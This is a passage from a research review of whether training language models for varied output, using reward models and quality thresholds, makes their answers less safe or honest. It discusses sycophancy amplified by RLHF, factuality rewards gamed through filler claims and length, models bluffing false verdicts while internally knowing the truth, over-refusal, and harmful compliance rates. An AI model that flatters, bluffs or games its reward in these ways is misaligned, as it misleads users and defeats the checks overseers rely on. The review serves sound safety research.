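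Near a threshold, a reward model has to distinguish answers that differ only slightly in quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They took 50 prompts with 15 answers each, collected 25 human ratings of every answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings with scores from six top-ranked reward models. The correlation was lower among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. The same was true of pairwise comparisons, which used another 12,500 human judgements.

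Some of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate on all answers. Suppose scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.6 across all answers. In a subset whose quality varies half as much, the same amount of random error would reduce the correlation to about 0.35. The drop therefore doesn't prove that reward models are less accurate when answers are similar in quality.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer that deserves a score of 0.8 passes 34% of the time, while one that deserves −1.0 passes about once in 30,000 times. Most wrongly accepted answers will therefore be ones that nearly deserved to pass, unless very bad answers are far more common. If diversity training produces many answers just below the threshold, the reward model will wrongly accept many of them.

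Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. If 12 people rate an answer 5 and 13 rate it 1, the average is 2.9, almost the same as if all 25 had rated it 3. A threshold on the average treats these answers alike, although about half the raters may have found the first one offensive. Jiang and colleagues asked about general quality on prompts without a single right answer, so their study is only indirect evidence about safety, and even less direct evidence about honesty.

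*Reward Auditor* provides evidence more closely related to safety. It measures how much a reward model's confidence in the better of two answers falls after changes that should not affect which one is better, such as adding typing errors to the prompt or translating both answers. If the gap between the scores shrinks from 2 to 1, for example, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. Ranking accuracy stays the same because the better answer still scores higher, but there is less room for a threshold between the two scores.

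The researchers counted 21 of 26 reward models as failing on conversational prompts. The models did worst when answers were translated or had words replaced with synonyms. Translation reduced one model's confidence by an average of 0.74 standard deviations. Safety and conversational prompts exposed far more weaknesses than mathematics and programming prompts did. The translation result is a concern for methods like MoDA, whose policies mixed languages when training did not penalise it, because switching languages to make answers more varied may also produce answers that the reward model is less able to judge.

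The researchers then used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one with ordinary conversational data and one with altered prompts and answers. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the policy trained with altered data did against the one trained with ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. GPT-5 judged the answers on logic, accuracy and depth. The training experiment did not include the safety prompts.

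### Flattery and false confidence

Sycophancy provides the most direct evidence on whether dishonest answers score high or low. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same covariance rule that decides between cases A and B. If a share p of a policy's answers agree with the user's false belief, and these answers score g points higher on average than the rest, then

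Cov(r, f) = p(1 − p) · g,

where f is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not. With p = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the covariance is 0.08, so increasing λ by 0.1 raises the share of agreeing answers by about 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers measured g on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy on these questions and less on the others.

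The effect of a threshold therefore varies by question. A policy that isn't optimised for the highest scores avoids some flattery when agreement scores higher (case B), but is trained less strongly towards the truth when correction scores higher (case A). On average, the second situation was more common. But average scores don't show how many agreeing answers would pass a particular threshold, and a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the outcome under strong optimisation.

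Human preferences explain only part of this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly the preferred and rejected answers in three preference datasets supported the user's claim. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more supportive of the two, minus how often it was the less supportive, in percentage points.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
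|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims. Chatbot Arena rewarded support for invalid moral claims even more strongly, while Community Alignment slightly penalised it. This is evidence against a general human taste for flattery. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. A reward model trained on few corrections of false claims may then overrate agreement with them. That error would come from missing data, and developers could reduce it by adding more prompts that call for correction.

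Replacing people with automated judges may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained a small language model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them, a modest effect given that the values were chosen to produce it.

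There is less evidence on confident falsehoods. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that both people and preference models sometimes favour convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones. Fein and colleagues also found that overconfidence persisted in good reward models. These results show that confidence and good writing can compensate for falsehood, but they do not measure how often confident false answers pass a threshold compared with hesitant ones.

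### Scores labelled "honesty" or "safety"

Some reward models score several qualities separately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes how ArmoRM scores objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. In the combined score, a high score on one quality can still make up for a low score on another. A developer could instead set a threshold on the honesty score alone, but this helps only if that score measures honesty.

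Labelling a reward model's separate scores with qualities such as honesty doesn't guarantee that it judges those qualities better. On RewardBench 2, ArmoRM did worse on both safety and factuality than the Skywork model of the same size, which gives only one score. The comparison used ArmoRM's combined score, so it doesn't show whether each separate score measures the quality it is named after. A fair test of an "honesty" score would use pairs of answers that differ in honesty but are equally long, helpful and well written. Otherwise, the score could succeed just by detecting good writing.

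Rewards designed for factual accuracy have failed in this way. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several of them and finds that they give high scores mainly for length, format or brevity. The FactGRPO reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. For every method that writes long answers, about two fifths of those answers contain such claims. FAITH rewards short answers. FLAME's reward scores the original model's answers higher than those of the model FLAME trained. When the researchers scored every method's answers with every reward, the rewards' scores conflicted with one another and with standard tests of factual accuracy.

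Filler claims could help a policy meet an honesty limit and also earn it a diversity reward, like the irrelevant text under DQO. Separate honesty constraints therefore need their own validation.

### Errors near the threshold and errors at the top

On RewardBench 2, bad answers mostly score below good ones, which points towards case A. If all four answers to each prompt passed the threshold, a policy that maximised QRM-Gemma-2-27B's score would give a bad answer to about 4% of the safety prompts and 22% of the factuality prompts. A policy that chose evenly among the four would give a bad answer 75% of the time. Only the direction of this difference is informative, because the benchmark's designers chose to include three bad answers for every good one, and a well-placed threshold would reject many of the bad ones.

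The sycophancy results are more mixed, resembling case A on 60% to 70% of questions and case B on the rest. Strong optimisation also makes case B more likely because it selects for answers whose scores are far too high. The overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues and the adversarial searches both found such answers, which ordinary ranking tests rarely include.

Missing data can produce a third pattern, in which flaws are about equally common at every score because the score carries almost no information about unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues found something close to this for answers outside the region their preference data covered. In such cases, moving the threshold would barely change the share of flawed answers.

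The evidence leans towards case A for ordinary answers and favours case B for heavily optimised ones, so neither case holds in general. The support for case A is stronger for open compliance with dangerous requests than for false claims. Diversity training can also lead a policy to produce unfamiliar answers, and a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. None of these studies measured how common unsafe or false answers are just above a threshold, so the size of the risk is unknown, even where its direction is fairly clear.

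## Whether varied outputs above the threshold are less safe or less honest

Another way to estimate the risk is to test trained models. A direct test would train a model for variety, using a learned reward model and a quality threshold, and then measure how safe and honest its varied answers are. MoDA and DivPO both train this way, and *Forty Shades of Blue* reports truthfulness scores for both. The other experiments on this question each lack a threshold, a learned reward model or training for variety, so their evidence is indirect.

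### Truthfulness after diversity training

The test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model must pick the true answer from a list that includes popular misconceptions. The table shows how often each model answered correctly in one attempt and, in brackets, in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | Before training | After MoDA | After DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% (55.1%) | 57.9% (86.5%) | 37.7% (76.3%) |
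| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 64.9% (82.5%) | 67.2% (82.5%) | 55.3% (83.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% (72.9%) | 54.7% (80.4%) | not tested |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.8% (82.6%) | 34.5% (77.5%) | not tested |

The one-attempt scores have standard errors of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain MoDA's small gains on Llama and on Qwen with reasoning. The other changes are too large for chance to explain, and they include both gains and losses.

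Truthfulness probably improved less than the jump from 22.2% to 57.9% suggests. The same untrained model scored 64.9% when it reasoned first, so it could already work out many of the answers. Without reasoning, it may often have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. A similar problem probably affected other scores, since the untrained Llama model got only 6.1% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. Two versions of DARLING also raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score, to 52.4% and 43.2%, although the first cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 84.5% to 63.5%. Several kinds of training therefore seem to correct whatever was lowering the score. The researchers did not test whether answer format was the cause, which they could do by counting the unreadable answers.

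Format is a less plausible explanation for the fall in GLM-4-9B's score. The same training raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 21.8% to 84.9% and on MMLU, a multiple-choice general knowledge test, from 35% to 83%. Among the seven general tests, its scores fell only on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The needless preambles that GLM-4-9B learned could have interfered with scoring, but the model may also have become more likely to choose misconceptions.

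DivPO's fall from 64.9% to 55.3% disappears when the model gets five attempts and only one has to be true. The trained model could still produce the true answer but did so less consistently, as would happen if training moved probability from right answers to wrong ones. A user who sees one answer would get a wrong one 45% of the time instead of 35%. Variety doesn't always reduce truthfulness on this test, though. String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that has the model use a random string as a source of variety, scored 72.8% with reasoning and needed no training.

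All of MoDA's scores in the table come from its standard mode, without role lines. Its average over the seven general tests was 1.6 points lower in the varied mode. If TruthfulQA accounted for the whole difference, its score would be about 11 points lower in that mode, and the fall could be even larger if scores on other tests rose. In a multiple-choice test, the model also can't invent a falsehood that isn't on the list, whereas MoDA's diversity reward applies to free text.

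### Errors in the varied answers themselves

Sample answers in *Forty Shades of Blue* show some of what a multiple-choice test misses. When asked for a cocktail made with rum, the untrained model suggested a margarita in three of six answers, and two of those recipes contained tequila but no rum. All six of MoDA's answers contained rum. One was a mojito, but the others had apparently invented names, such as "The Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean", and one came with a legend about a ghost ship. Training for variety removed one kind of error but added apparent inventions. An invented drink would suit someone who wants a new recipe but mislead someone who wants to order it in a bar.

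Another prompt called for a random chess move in reply to White's opening move. Several of the untrained model's answers described a pawn move as developing a knight. One of MoDA's answers gave a second move for White instead of a reply for Black. Two others listed five options, stated that one would be chosen by a method like rolling a five-sided die, and then gave the result. Neither answer contains evidence of a fair draw, and both gave the same result in the same words.

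The researchers chose these examples to illustrate variety, so they are not evidence of how common such errors are. But they show that comparing only the number of false answers would miss a change in the kind of false answer.

### Rewards for saying more

A reward can also encourage broader content within a single answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a rubric, which lists the points that a full answer should include. They trained Qwen3-4B with several combinations of three rewards:

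- The grounding reward G is 1 if every sentence in the answer has support from the supplied document or reliable knowledge, and 0 otherwise.
- The rubric score C rises from 0 to 0.8 as the answer covers the required points, then up to 1 as it covers optional ones.
- The preference reward P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

AI judges provided all three rewards. The combined reward in the table is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P.

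| Training reward | Fully supported answers | Average rubric score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding the rubric score alone more than halved the share of fully supported answers. Rewarding grounding alone almost doubled that share, partly because the model said less. The combined reward improved both measures, but each by less than training on that measure alone did. Results were similar for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2%.

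The rubric-trained model probably made more unsupported claims per answer mainly because it made more claims, so the fall under the rubric reward does not mean that each claim became less reliable. If the untrained model's 16 claims each had the same independent chance of being supported by the sources, that chance would be about 91%. At that rate, only 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully supported, but 9.7% of the rubric-trained model's answers were. This calculation is rough because the scores are averages over four different tests, but it fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures.

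This experiment had no quality threshold and did not reward differences between answers. It is relevant to thresholds because a reward model that favours full answers without checking each claim could accept many answers that contain a few false details. The experiment also found that training on grounding alone, a strict honesty check, cut Qwen's win rate on creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas training on the rubric alone raised it to 37.6%. A filter that rejects any answer with an unsupported claim could therefore make a model more honest by making it say less, which would work against the purpose of diversity training.

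### When bluffing pays

A false answer is more clearly dishonest if the model has the information to give a true one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how a reward can train a model to answer falsely despite having that information. In one task, a language model reads a computer program and says whether it is correct or buggy. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of r if an automatic checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check, so it can always get b on a buggy program by bluffing.

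Let p be the probability that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. An honest attempt pays p · r on average and a bluff pays b, so honesty pays better when

p · r / b > 1.

One of the models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b. This simple rule leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on those programs makes the model more likely to say "correct" everywhere. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bottman and Oblomkov prove that a training step makes the model more honest exactly when

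p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate at that point in training, weighted toward programs for which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ measures the pull from the correct programs. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for them, so honesty can fall at first and then recover.

Tests of the rule used small models in three settings: code, logic puzzles, and school mathematics with an option to say "I don't know". With p measured before training, no run where p · r / b was above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided this outcome because practice raised the success rate in time. On the easier logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Honesty collapsed in all four additional runs that received random rewards with the same average at the start. Those rewards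 did not increase as the model improved.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the mathematics setting, unlike the other two, the unchecked answer is "I don't know", so a collapse there means the model declines questions it could answer, which is over-refusal more than lying.

On the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still detect the correct verdict after the model's honesty had fallen sharply. The model therefore still had information about the truth when it gave false answers. This is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a lower TruthfulQA score, which may only reflect ignorance.

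The "threshold" in this study is a ratio of payments, and the experiments used neither a learned reward model nor a diversity reward. Still, the same comparison suggests how a diversity reward could encourage bluffing. Suppose that a question has no known answer, and that honest admissions of ignorance lie 0.02 apart in embedding distance while invented answers lie 0.15 apart. MoDA's diversity reward would then be 2 for an admission that passes the gate and 15 for an invented answer that does. Even if the gate accepted every admission, it would have to reject about 87% of the invented answers before admissions earned more reward on average, ignoring differences in the quality reward. No experiment has tested this inference, but it suggests that unanswerable questions are a good place to look for dishonesty caused by diversity training.

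### Safety after fine-tuning for variety

The clearest safety measurements come from supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither a reward model nor a quality threshold. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare the standard training loss with two that preserve variety. The first, GEM, trains less strongly on words that already have a high probability. Their own method, TOFU, does this too and also gives extra weight to low-probability words. With TOFU's settings, this extra weight is about 38 times as large for a word with a probability of 20% as for one at 80%.

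They drew ten answers to each of 100 harmful requests from two test sets, Malicious Instruct and HarmBench, and counted every failure to refuse as unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from the two models they classed as safety-tuned.

| Training loss | Qwen3-8B, Malicious Instruct | Phi-4, Malicious Instruct | Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | Phi-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.4 | 49.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
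| TOFU | 56.8 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| GEM | 61.9 | 56.7 | 83.4 | 82.2 |

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU does not make safety-tuned models less safe. The rate of unsafe answers rose in three of their four comparisons with standard training, but all the changes were about three points or less and could be chance. GEM's increases of more than seven points on Malicious Instruct are harder to attribute to chance. Four other models gave unsafe answers at least 86% of the time with every loss function, so they had little room to get worse.

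Safety seems to depend on how a method creates variety as well as how much it creates. TOFU's answers to short prompts shared fewer words and phrases with one another than GEM's did, yet TOFU's unsafe rate was lower in all four columns.

TOFU and GEM barely changed scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests. A third method, λ-PR, produced the most varied text but often lowered both these scores and the quality of its writing. Each model gave only its most likely answer, so the tests measure whether training preserved knowledge, not whether varied answers are accurate.

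The mathematics results resemble DivPO's on TruthfulQA. When Qwen-2.5-Math-7B made 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 60.1% to 46.8%. Accuracy per attempt fell even though sampling was less random with TOFU, which would normally raise it. Variety helps here because a program can pick out the right answer, but a user asking for advice usually has no such program.

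### More varied training data

Developers can also seek variety by collecting example answers from several sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models on similar questions with answers from people, from one language model or from several. Answers from several models generally helped the fine-tuned models keep a wider range of output. They also sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests, including some written to get around safety training. They looked especially at responses that scored at least 4 out of 5 for both harm and quality, because a clear, detailed answer can do more damage than a confused one.

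Of the four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, the one trained on a single source gave 36% of these most dangerous answers, more than an equal share of 25%, which suggests that varied data can be safer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the size of the source models. Dangerous answers became less common when a medium-sized model replaced a small one as the single source, but when several models supplied the data, dangerous answers became more common as those models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models may give conflicting signals about when to refuse.

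The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate diversity as the cause, because the source models also differed in style and safety training. They judged harm with Llama-3.1-70B, which was also one of the models they fine-tuned and tested, so the judge may have shared some of that model's errors. Like the TOFU experiments, theirs used no reward model or threshold.

Comparisons of ordinary preference training add little evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained an older model, LLaMA-7B, with four common methods, none of which rewards variety. The methods generally reduced variety of meaning compared with supervised fine-tuning and improved factual accuracy on new kinds of prompts. PPO, which is reward-based, and DPO did best on safety. This doesn't show that narrower output caused the improvements, because the training also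 taught the models what people prefer, partly through examples about safety. DPO's answers even became more factual when sampling was more random.

### Revealing bad answers and making them more common

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that safety training usually makes unsafe answers rare but does not remove them, and that more varied sampling from safety-tuned models turns up more of them. An unsafe answer from a model trained for variety therefore does not by itself show that training for variety created the problem.

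Suppose a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time. If an application shows six independent answers instead of one, the chance that a user sees at least one bad answer rises from 1% to 5.9%. If diversity training also raises the rate of bad answers to 3%, that chance rises to 16.7%. The first increase comes from showing more answers and the second from training. An evaluation that reports only whether any of the six answers was bad would combine the two effects.

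Comparing rates per answer, with the same prompts and sampling settings, separates the two effects. By this measure, DivPO made the reasoning model answer TruthfulQA wrongly more often, and GEM probably led to unsafe answers more often than standard fine-tuning did. Neither result shows that training created kinds of failure the original model could never produce.

Developers can check more directly whether training made a dangerous answer more likely, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. They can calculate how likely the original model was to give that answer. Any exact wording will have a tiny probability, even for an ordinary answer, so they would need to compare it with harmless answers of similar length and also consider other wordings with the same meaning. If the trained model gives these wordings a much higher probability than the original model did, training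 has made the failure more common, even if the original model was already capable of it.

If training raises the failure rate, weakening the diversity reward or strengthening the KL penalty may help. If more sampling only reveals a failure the original model already had, that model needs repair too, because its ordinary users will occasionally encounter the same failure.

### Comparisons still missing

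None of these studies measures how often a model trained with a quality gate and a diversity reward gives unsafe answers. None reports a separate numerical truthfulness score for MoDA's varied mode or includes human fact-checking of its free-text answers. The most useful experiment would train three policies from the same starting model, using the same reward model and prompts. The first would maximise the reward model's score, the second would earn a quality reward that levels off above the threshold, and the third would earn that same reward plus a diversity reward. Comparing the first two would show the effect of removing the incentive for very high scores, and comparing the last two would show the effect of rewarding variety.

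Each policy would answer dangerous requests, ordinary factual questions and questions with no known answer. Judges would label the answers without seeing their scores or knowing which policy produced them, then report the share of bad answers in each band of scores. Retraining the third policy with different thresholds and KL penalties would show whether changing either one reduces the share of bad answers. The test should cover both of MoDA's modes.

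The experiment would need more answers than most of the safety tests described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers from each policy. Ten answers to the same request are not fully independent, so researchers should use many different requests. Two passes through MoDA's training data take only about 24 hours on four H200 GPUs. Expert labels for honesty would probably cost more than this training, because someone must check each factual claim.
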